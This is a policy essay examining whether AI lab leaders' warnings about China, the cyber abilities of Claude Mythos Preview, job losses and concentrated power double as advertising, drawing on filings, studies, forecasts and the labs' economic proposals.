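Fear of Chinese AI did not start with lab leaders. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out and long before Altman made China his main theme. Feith (2026), a former US official working at a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that export controls were important to preserving American security. *Beyond Chips*, from the American Action Forum, another think tank, explains that specialists concentrate on computing power because China has its own data, skilled workers and factories, and computing power is one of the few inputs that controls can still keep scarce.

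Concern from independent specialists makes it harder to dismiss the labs' warnings as a sales technique, but it supports some of the labs' requests much better than others. A security specialist with no shares in an AI company has good reasons to want fewer advanced chips in China and better protection against theft at American labs. Those reasons don't apply as naturally to letting the labs use novels for free or protecting them from California's legislature. The specialists also get some of their evidence from the companies. Feith, for example, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what was at stake.

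Independent analysts also disagree. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief among American policymakers, think tanks and companies that whoever builds AGI first will win everything. If the second country to build AGI would be only somewhat worse off, speed matters much less and the case for skipping safety tests is weak.

### Controls and cooperation in 2026

Amodei accepts most of that belief. In his June 2026 essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He rejected the idea that the United States should mainly try to spread its technology around the world, which was close to OpenAI's 2025 proposal. He returned instead to the coalition of democracies from his 2024 essay, and wanted its members to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another. Other countries could join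 once they met its standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. He also supported two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step toward tighter export controls.

The Chinese government could hardly join on those terms, since members would have to reject the use of AI for repression. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies slow the improvement of their models. In the last of three steps, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. This proposal didn't require China to become a member or change its political system.

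Export controls and cooperation can be combined. By widening the American lead, controls let American labs spend more time on testing without falling behind, as in the example of the six-month delay. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits that inspectors can check. In 2025 the labs had mostly used China as a reason to go faster, but Amodei now treated the American lead as what made it possible to slow down.

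Beijing would have to accept limits on its AI while another country tried to keep it permanently behind. It might agree if its leaders feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does, or if the United States offered enough chips in return. Otherwise, each new restriction gives China another reason to build its own chips. Once it can, the United States will have much less to bargain with.

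## Warnings as advertising to investors, customers and recruits

A warning about AI can help the company that issues it even if no government acts on it. A model that could break into a bank's computers must be very good at programming, so anyone who believes the warning also learns that the product is powerful. According to 404 Media, many of the industry's most vocal critics would call such "fear-mongering" self-serving because it makes AI companies seem more valuable.

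### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, popularized the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He meant criticism that accepts a seller's claims about a technology but replaces the seller's excitement with dread. Suppose a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behavior. A critic who writes a book about how frightening this is, without checking whether the company can do it, endorses the company's claim for free. Readers then worry about a power that may not exist and give less attention to real but duller problems.

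On a podcast about Vinsel's essay on criti-hype, Vice applied the term to AI, suggesting that predictions of doom often come from people with something to sell. That stretches the term a little, because Vinsel was criticizing academics and journalists. When a chief executive exaggerates the power of his own product, that is ordinary hype. It becomes criti-hype when outsiders repeat the claim without testing it.

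The argument also works only for dangers that require skill, such as hacking, weapon design and escape from human control, because warning about them makes the product look capable. False answers, leaked personal data and discrimination are defects, which nobody admires. If lab leaders were mainly advertising, they would dwell on the dangers that require skill and avoid mentioning defects. Altman's written testimony of 2023 doesn't fit this prediction well, since most of it was about privacy, false answers and other ordinary problems.

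### What each audience would have to believe

For a warning to attract investors, they would have to believe that the company can earn money from the dangerous ability before a government stops it. Suppose they give a lab a 10% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion if it can sell its models freely, and a 5% chance that the government will prevent that. Ignoring all other outcomes, the lab is worth $95 billion. If a frightening demonstration raises the first chance to 12% and the second to 15%, the lab is worth $102 billion. If the second rises to 25% instead, the lab is worth $90 billion. The same warning can therefore attract investors or put them off, depending on how they expect politicians to respond.

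For a warning to attract customers, they need to believe that the model's dangerous skill is useful to them and that the danger will mostly fall on someone else. A bank may want a model that finds holes in its software, but not one that might act without permission inside its network. Warnings about criminals should therefore be better advertising than warnings about loss of control. Cyberattacks are a special case, because customers who fear attackers with powerful models have a reason to buy one for defense.

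A warning about AI attracts worried engineers only if they believe that somebody will build the technology anyway and that this company will do it more carefully than the others. Otherwise, the warning is a good reason for them to work in another industry. Recruits are also harder to fool for long than investors or customers, because they see the company from the inside after they join.

### GPT-2 in 2019

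When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version of the model. It warned that people could use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, ran OpenAI's policy work.

Some researchers objected immediately, including Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, who accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the warning can't have been aimed at customers, but it could have been aimed at investors and recruits. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm the following month and Microsoft's investment in July.

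OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had already built and released their own copy in August. GPT-2 did not cause the flood of convincing fake news that people had feared. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, people greeted GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, with enthusiasm, and society has adjusted to the flaws of later models.

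But OpenAI was right about the type of danger. Within a few years, people were using much better models to fill websites with junk and write propaganda. OpenAI had also described the delay as an experiment in releasing models responsibly, which is easier to run on a model that turns out to be fairly harmless. The episode shows that a lab can misjudge when a danger will arrive, but not that it invented the danger to get attention.

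### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Seven years later, Anthropic restricted a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe once such abilities spread. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

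Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software first. It promised them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that they would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. The arrangement was a safety measure, but it also let some of the world's largest buyers of software try the model for free.

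According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt", as OpenAI's had in 2019. Marcus was harsher in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointing out that Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply after the warning, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. Claude Fable 5 went on general release on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for its stock market listing (Goldman, 2026).

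The June release followed a plan Anthropic had announced in April, which weakens Marcus's suspicion about how quickly it came. Anthropic had said then that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, and that it would first try out new safeguards on a less dangerous one. Two months was still a short time to develop defenses against a threat to the world's banks and power grids. Anthropic also widened access in steps, admitting about 150 more organizations on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

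Outsiders could test this warning far better than the one about GPT-2. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was more capable than earlier ones and significantly better at simulated attacks that require many steps. The same tests showed that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, as Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* explains.

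*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, plausibly between three and 13, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some skeptics had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that they disagreed partly because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

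The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. But the partners had begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools they already used. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

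Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction matches the stronger evidence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, wrote for the company that it was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, also found the restriction reasonable in his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

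Marcus took the absence of a disaster as a sign that people had panicked needlessly. That absence is poor evidence either way, because Anthropic gave defenders a head start and then released the model with filters. GPT-2 was a clearer test, since OpenAI eventually published the whole model and anyone could misuse it.

Goldman describes another restriction that is hard to explain as advertising because it was secret. Anthropic had limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research, and it withdrew the policy after the release. The limit could have slowed automated AI research, but it could also have slowed competitors.

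### Amodei on recruits, customers and the media

Amodei admits that a reputation for safety brings commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the practice, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sees a similar effect "sometimes" with customers and the media.

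Amodei calls this the Race to the Top and presents it as a way to improve the whole industry. A competitor that doesn't care about safety may still adopt a safety practice to stop losing engineers, so the method depends on the commercial reward. His request to recruits partly supports his account. A company that only wanted a hiring advantage would prefer that competitors not know how it got one, because they could copy the practice and remove the advantage. But each recruit who passes on the message also advertises Anthropic.

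The recruiting advantage could be worth a lot of money. If 1,000 researchers each accepted $500,000 a year less to work at a company they trusted, the company would save $500 million a year. Amodei gives no such figures, and he doesn't say how many candidates chose Anthropic mainly for its safety practices rather than its pay, shares or models.

His account is also difficult to test because he gives commercial success a moral purpose. He thinks the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, although he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. If he is right, almost anything that helps Anthropic sell more can count as progress on safety. He wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points", and those decisions are better evidence of conviction than practices that paid for themselves. The approximate loss of revenue is known for one of them, the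 2025 refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies.

Amodei is also describing rewards for safety practices, not for warnings. A company could test its models carefully without mentioning extinction, and business customers mostly seem to care about the testing. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. An Anthropic executive told him that many customers trusted the model to do what they asked.

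Even these customers rarely chose Claude for safety alone. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business largely because it performed better at tasks such as writing code. The design software company Figma chose it for a coding product while continuing to use OpenAI and Google models elsewhere. Kahn also thought price could become a weakness for Anthropic, since competitors' models were much cheaper. Customers drawn mainly by Anthropic's reputation for safety would be less likely to leave for a cheaper model that was almost as good.

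### What companies disclose when investors can sue

Executives can exaggerate in interviews with little legal risk, but a company that misleads investors in an official filing may face lawsuits and fines. In the United States, listed companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have published annual reports for years. SpaceX and Anthropic have published prospectuses, but their first annual reports aren't due until 2027. OpenAI has not listed its shares and doesn't have to publish either document.

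Three studies compare what large numbers of companies disclose about AI. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines American annual reports, and *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) examines British ones. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the websites, policy documents and annual reports of 200 of the world's largest companies.

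| Study | Sample | Share mentioning an AI risk | What was rare or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 30,000 reports by more than 7,000 companies, for 2020 to 2024 | 4% for 2020, 43% for 2024 | Dangerous capabilities and job losses, in a close reading of 50 companies |
| Jaworski and Sutton | 9,821 reports by 1,362 companies, from 2020 to early 2026 | 2.8% in 2020, 41.2% in 2025 | Concrete detail about a risk and its controls, which 4.3% of reports gave in 2025 |
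| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents by 200 companies, collected in early 2026 | 68% of the largest 100, an estimated 38% of the largest 1,000 | Concentration of power and unsafe racing, which none of the largest 100 mentioned |

Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so it's unsurprising that they don't mention catastrophe. But Saeri and colleagues found 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the largest 100 companies. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, while only two acknowledged that it can act against human goals. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't included because neither had listed its shares by December 2025, when the researchers chose the sample.

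Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the filings of ten large technology companies closely, including those of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. On average, a filing contained 17 sentences about legal risks from AI, 11 about competition and eight about harm to society. The companies tended to blame such harm on outsiders who misuse AI. Meta, for example, warned that it might not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties did with the technology. None of the filings mentioned dangerous capabilities, although the head of Alphabet's AI lab had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

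In documents written for investors, the large developers mostly describe defects, costs and lawsuits, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from companies that use danger as advertising. They were doing so before the current boom. Microsoft warned in its 2018 annual report that algorithms might be flawed and data biased, and Alphabet soon added a warning about ethical and legal problems. The main exception is cyberattacks and weapons, which 35 of the largest 100 companies mentioned, but a company may mention AI-assisted hacking because it expects to be the victim.

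Legal incentives explain some of the difference. Companies must report risks to their shareholders' money, which aren't the same as risks to the public. A general warning can help a company defend itself in court, while a detailed one might help somebody sue it. Jaworski and Sutton suggest this as one reason for vague reports, along with fear of investors' reactions and a lack of good internal procedures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also punished companies for exaggerated claims about their AI. Lawyers therefore have reasons to remove both frank admissions and alarming boasts, so a company's leaders may believe in a catastrophic risk that its filing doesn't mention.

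The two larger studies also relied partly on keyword searches. Jaworski and Sutton used a language model to sort the passages and checked it against 474 examples labeled by one person, so the figure of 4.3% is approximate. The gap between 41% and 4% is still too wide for modest errors to explain.

Anthropic was in a different legal position when it mentioned existential risks in its prospectus. Amodei had been publishing essays about catastrophe for years. If the prospectus had left the subject out and something had then gone wrong, shareholders' lawyers could have quoted those essays against the company.

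### Valuations and sales

Marcus's observation that Anthropic's valuation rose after the Mythos warning doesn't show that the warning caused the rise. Anthropic's revenue was already growing fast, and the company attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which customers would have paid for even if nobody had mentioned danger. Researchers could separate the effect of the warning from that of the model's skill by comparing how many customers and how much investment similarly capable models attracted when released with and without an alarming announcement. GPT-5.5 is a possible comparison, although it was weaker at developing attacks.

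Anthropic bought a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 and used it to criticize OpenAI for putting advertisements in its chatbot, according to Axios (2026). If Anthropic thought fear was its best sales pitch, it might have told viewers how dangerous its own models were instead. But the general public is not the market for an expensive coding model, and a warning that frightens television viewers might still interest a bank's head of security.

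Warnings can also drive buyers away. A company's lawyers may object to relying on a product that its maker calls dangerous, and a government that takes the warning seriously may restrict sales. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, written for public relations professionals, argues that scarcity creates desire in fashion, but in AI it also creates suspicion and attracts regulators. Kahn found that Anthropic's position on safety had alienated officials in the Trump administration, and that its warnings about jobs had caused a dispute with the head of Salesforce, one of its business partners.

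Holding a model back costs sales too. If general access to Mythos Preview would have brought in $300 million a month, two months of restriction cost Anthropic $600 million in revenue, six times the maximum value of the credits. The loss would be much smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone anyway.

Some of the disadvantage remained after the wider release, because filters that stop criminals also stop professional software testers. In October Anthropic expanded a program that lets qualified security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks. Until Anthropic approves them, these customers have to use a weaker version of the ability it had publicly warned about.

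## Job losses: who warns, and what they propose

AI lab leaders generally do talk about job losses, though they are often said to avoid the subject. In 2023, when a senator asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, he named jobs, and Amodei has since made one of the most alarming employment forecasts of any chief executive. The claim is fairer about documents for investors, since Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found hardly any mention of job losses in the annual reports they read closely. The labs propose many ways to help people who lose work, but taxpayers would pay for most of them.

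### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" the problem. He described one possible future in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year, but 20% of people have no job.

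Journalists have since made the forecast sound bigger or more certain. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, left out "entry-level" and referred to 50% of white-collar jobs. When Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the jobs "will be gone", although he had written only that they could be.

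The two parts of the forecast also differ in scale. The American labor force has about 170 million people, and about 4% of them were unemployed when he spoke. Unemployment of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and 20% would mean about 27 million more. Losing half of entry-level office jobs might put 10 million more people out of work, but reaching 27 million would probably require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too.

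Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* that Amodei's later statements have varied. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed and badly paid people. In May he sounded more hopeful, arguing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive.

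This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. The argument works only if demand grows at least as fast as output per worker. If each worker produces ten times as much but customers want only five times as much, half the workers lose their jobs. By June, Amodei was warning in a footnote that AI might advance too quickly for this mechanism to work, and in the main text that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

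### The other leaders

Altman has changed his tone more than his view. On a podcast in June 2025 he predicted that many jobs would disappear but that people would keep finding new things to do. In February 2026 he was still saying that not even a chief executive's job was safe (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*). In May he told the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that he was "delighted to be wrong", because AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. He added that those losses might still come. He also said that he had tried letting AI answer his messages but had gone back to writing them himself, and that this had persuaded him that people value dealing with one another.

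OpenAI's economists had already taken a calmer position. Morningstar reports that in April they estimated that 18% of American jobs were at relatively higher risk in the near term, but thought even these jobs were more likely to change or grow in number than to disappear.

Suleyman gave a stronger warning than Altman, and later a stronger reassurance. He forecast that AI could automate most white-collar work within 18 months, but had reversed that claim by June 2026. Microsoft charges for much of its office software by the user, so a customer that lays off staff needs fewer licenses. This gives Suleyman a commercial reason to reassure people, but it doesn't explain his original forecast.

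Jensen Huang of Nvidia has been the most consistent optimist. According to Rogelberg, Huang believes AI won't change the number of jobs and will benefit employees who learn to use it. Nvidia sells chips whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and has little to gain from a public backlash.

Hassabis has treated job losses as a real but lesser worry. In June 2025 he told CNN he was more concerned about bad actors getting hold of AI than about a jobs apocalypse. At Davos in January 2026, appearing beside Amodei, he said he expected AI to begin affecting entry-level jobs and internships that year. Other chief executives at Davos thought Amodei's timetable was too fast, according to *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026).

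Rogelberg points out that Altman and Amodei softened their forecasts while their companies were preparing to sell shares. The timing doesn't fit Amodei well, because Anthropic confidentially filed for its listing at the start of June and he warned of job losses again on June 10. In the same week as Altman's reversal, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labor "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). A church conference on ethics may have invited that kind of warning, but Olah could have chosen another theme if Anthropic had wanted to calm people before its listing.

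Selling shares also doesn't give a company a clear reason to play job losses up or down. Like a warning about hacking, a warning of mass unemployment can make investors fear new laws, but it also implies that the product can do an enormous amount of paid work.

### A warning to workers, an estimate for customers

Axios noted that on the day of his 2025 interview, Amodei had been on stage promoting his models' ability to write code. His forecast is a warning to office workers that their jobs may be in danger, but employers can also read it as an estimate of savings. Suppose a company pays 1,000 junior employees $80,000 each, or $80 million a year. If AI could do half of that work for a tenth of the cost, the company would save $36 million a year by cutting 500 jobs.

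Anthropic was expected to make a similar case to investors, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on August 25, 2026. The company was likely to tell them that its total addressable market, the revenue it would earn in a year if it won every customer in its market, exceeded $30 trillion. Anthropic based the figure on "the full scope of work" that AI models could complete, according to Reuters' account of the report, which The Standard published as *Anthropic expected to tell investors it sees over US$30 trillion*.

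The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki explained the reasoning to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. He said that if Claude can write code from start to finish, its market is essentially the labor market for that code. This was Brunicki's interpretation, not Anthropic's. The work AI could do might also include work that nobody does today because it costs too much.

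The $30 trillion figure is hard to take literally. The world produces about $120 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of that as pay, so $30 trillion is about half of all wages. Customers would expect AI to cost less than the people it replaces. If it cost a fifth as much, AI companies would have to replace $150 trillion of labor to earn $30 trillion, which is impossible unless the economy grows enormously. The investment writer Fred Hickey called the claim absurd.

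Such numbers are common before share sales. In 2026 SpaceX estimated its market at $28.5 trillion, and in 2019 Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting the miles people travel in private cars and on public transport. Brunicki expected professional investors to concentrate on nearer targets, such as Anthropic's reported aim of almost $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of $30 trillion. He thought small investors were more likely to believe the $30 trillion figure.

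In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but cites the $30 trillion as a sign that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". The figure shows that Anthropic can profit from the change Amodei warns about, but not that he exaggerates the danger to sell the product. If AI can replace most office work, both the warning and the sales pitch are correct.

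Amodei defends his warnings by saying that people can't prepare for job losses they don't know about. "The first step is warn", he told Axios in 2025, and he asked those who accused him of hype to consider what would happen if he was right. In his June 2026 essay he wrote that he wanted policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt, and that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also wrote that Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the staff they have, rather than only cut costs.

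His answer is reasonable, but a mistaken warning can do harm too. A student who gave up programming in 2025 because of his forecast may regret it, since a year later the recruitment site Indeed listed over 18% more software engineering jobs, while openings overall had fallen by 4.3%.

### Employment so far

US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among others, though employers were hiring fewer young people in the most exposed jobs. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, found no significant change in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs by late May, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and some of them blamed AI. But Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's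 chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any job cut.

Amodei's warning goes well beyond what has happened so far, although his five years don't end until May 2030. McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027. If both men are right, nearly all of the rise to 10% will have to happen in less than three years. Anthropic's own economist was also able to publish findings this awkward for his chief executive, which counts slightly against the idea of a coordinated scare.

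Some concern about job losses comes from people with no AI product to sell. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who has long doubted that AI will raise productivity much, now thinks it will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. His forecast is slower than Amodei's, and also milder because many displaced workers find other jobs.

### Anthropic's proposals

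Amodei's first suggestion, in the 2025 interview, was a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn whenever someone uses a model and redistribute it. He acknowledged that this was against his economic interest. At 3%, the tax would have cost Anthropic about $490 million on its revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

A year later, alongside Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* with different measures for three levels of disruption. The government would prepare at around 5% unemployment, expand temporary support at around 10%, and replace lost income for a large share of the workforce if unemployment exceeded its historical peaks.

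Anthropic puts better measurement first. It wants more funding for government statistics and a requirement that AI labs, including Anthropic, report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. The requirement would be a small burden for Anthropic because it already publishes an index of how people use Claude in different occupations.

Wage insurance helps people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one. If a worker went from $80,000 a year to $55,000 and the insurance covered half the gap, the government would pay her $12,500 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that the policy can fund itself, because people return to work sooner, pay more tax and claim less unemployment benefit. It also admits that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

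Retention incentives are tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. Taxpayers would again pay, and part of the money would go to companies that buy AI, including Anthropic's customers. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can attract fraud and keep unproductive companies in business.

Anthropic also proposes investment accounts that would eventually cover every working-age American and could hold shares in AI companies. Who pays depends on how the accounts would get the shares, which Anthropic leaves open. If AI companies had to donate them, the companies' owners would lose part of their wealth. If the government bought them, demand for the shares would rise.

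If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would want the government to extend unemployment benefits automatically and help people whose benefits had run out. It would also support rules on how fast companies replace workers, as long as they applied to all companies, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

For the worst case, Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, and possible payments such as a universal basic income, a regular sum for everyone. It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The token tax, earlier suggested at a specific rate, is now one of several options and has no rate. Amodei's forecast tops out at 20% unemployment, below the American record of about 25% in the 1930s, so even if he is right, the country might never reach the level at which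 Anthropic would consider new taxes on AI companies.

Anthropic promised $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for early-career fellowships, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. The $350 million total is large for research, but less than six months of the token tax would have cost. The money pays for studies and training, not for a campaign to pass any of the measures.

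### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI published *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* two months earlier, in April 2026. The paper lists a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share of AI-driven growth, benefits that follow workers from job to job, and support payments that expand automatically when disruption passes a set level. OpenAI also wants employers to turn gains from AI into better pay or shorter hours. The Decoder mentions pilot programs for a four-day week without a pay cut, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

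How much a lab would owe depends on whether the tax applies to profits or revenue. If "earnings" means profits, a lab that spends more than it takes in would owe nothing. A 3% tax on revenue, like the one Amodei floated, would cost OpenAI $1.5 billion a year at its current annualized revenue of $50 billion.

Some of the ideas would help OpenAI directly. It wants governments to treat access to AI as essential infrastructure, which would bring it more users, and to work with companies on expanding the power grid, which would supply its data centers. In *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, the think tank Searchlight found a solid foundation of redistributive ideas in the plan, but advised lawmakers to take OpenAI's financial interest into account and hold it to its stated values.

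OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion, and none of them commits the company to anything. OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its own models, far less than Anthropic promised.

Huamani reports that Altman has since met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a more costly plan, which would put stock from AI companies into a public wealth fund. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $200 for each American. President Trump also said in June that he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public.

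| Proposal | Who would pay | Would it bind the AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: better measurement | Taxpayers, with a small reporting cost for labs | Yes, if it becomes law |
| Anthropic: wage insurance | Government | No |
| Anthropic: retention incentives | Taxpayers | No |
| Anthropic: rules on the pace of displacement | Companies that have to slow down | Possibly, at about 10% unemployment and only if everyone is covered |
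| Anthropic: long-term income support | Possibly AI companies, investors or consumers, through taxes | Only through a tax it has not specified |
| OpenAI: automatic safety net | Government | No |
| OpenAI: four-day week pilots | Mainly employers | No |
| OpenAI: taxes on capital gains and AI earnings | Top earners and companies that profit from AI | Yes, if they become law, but it proposes no rate |
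| OpenAI: public wealth fund | Undecided, possibly AI companies through their stock | Only if they have to contribute |

### Softer rules for jobs than for catastrophe

Both companies propose firmer rules for catastrophic risk than for job losses. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model, and OpenAI's proposals include audits of a few highly capable models before and after release. In his June essay, Amodei calls Anthropic's plan for testing models "a legislative proposal" and its plan for jobs "a policy framework". The bill that Anthropic showed to Congress in October dealt with catastrophic risk. Anthropic's $20 million political donation went to a group that supports AI safeguards in general, and Brockman's money went to a campaign for lighter AI rules. Neither company is known to have spent a comparable sum to persuade Congress to tax AI companies for the benefit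 of displaced workers.

There are good reasons to treat job losses differently from biological weapons. A government can compensate someone who loses a job, but not someone who dies in an epidemic. Before releasing a model, a lab can test whether it helps people make a biological weapon, but not how many accountants it will put out of work, because that depends on how thousands of employers choose to use it. The labs also know more about testing models than about labor policy.

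The difference also suits the labs' business. A lab can block AI's ability to design weapons and lose few sales, because customers don't buy AI for that. But a strict limit on replacing workers would reduce demand, since customers buy AI to get work done with fewer people. Anthropic goes further than OpenAI by accepting in principle that such a limit may become necessary, but it would wait until unemployment reached about 10%, when almost 10 million more Americans would already be out of work.

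## Concentrated power: whose power the companies discuss

AI lab leaders often warn that AI could give a few people too much power. They usually mean the Chinese government, their own government or a competing lab. Amodei has also warned about AI companies, including his own, but he proposes milder limits for them than for governments.

A company risks little by talking about somebody else's power, and doing so can attract donors, recruits or public money. One test of how far its concern extends is whether it supports remedies that would reduce its own control.

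### The fear of Google

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In a May 2015 email that came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* also quotes Musk's fear that DeepMind would win with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

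Altman soon described an alternative in which individuals would have the benefits of AI but a very small group would have the final say. According to Tech Emails, a website that collects such correspondence, he wanted to build the first general AI and use it "for individual empowerment". In the same message he suggested that five people, including himself and Musk, should decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious. In another email, which OpenAI has published, he planned a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The board would have to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

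The founders raised the same fear about one another in 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company and Musk wanted to run it. Brockman and Sutskever told him they shared his worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board in early 2018.

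Private emails are better evidence of conviction than speeches because they weren't written to impress the public. Altman, however, had a financial reason to echo Musk's existing distrust of DeepMind. In February 2016, he asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. Brockman and Sutskever's message is stronger evidence than Altman's emails because they risked losing their main donor by sending it.

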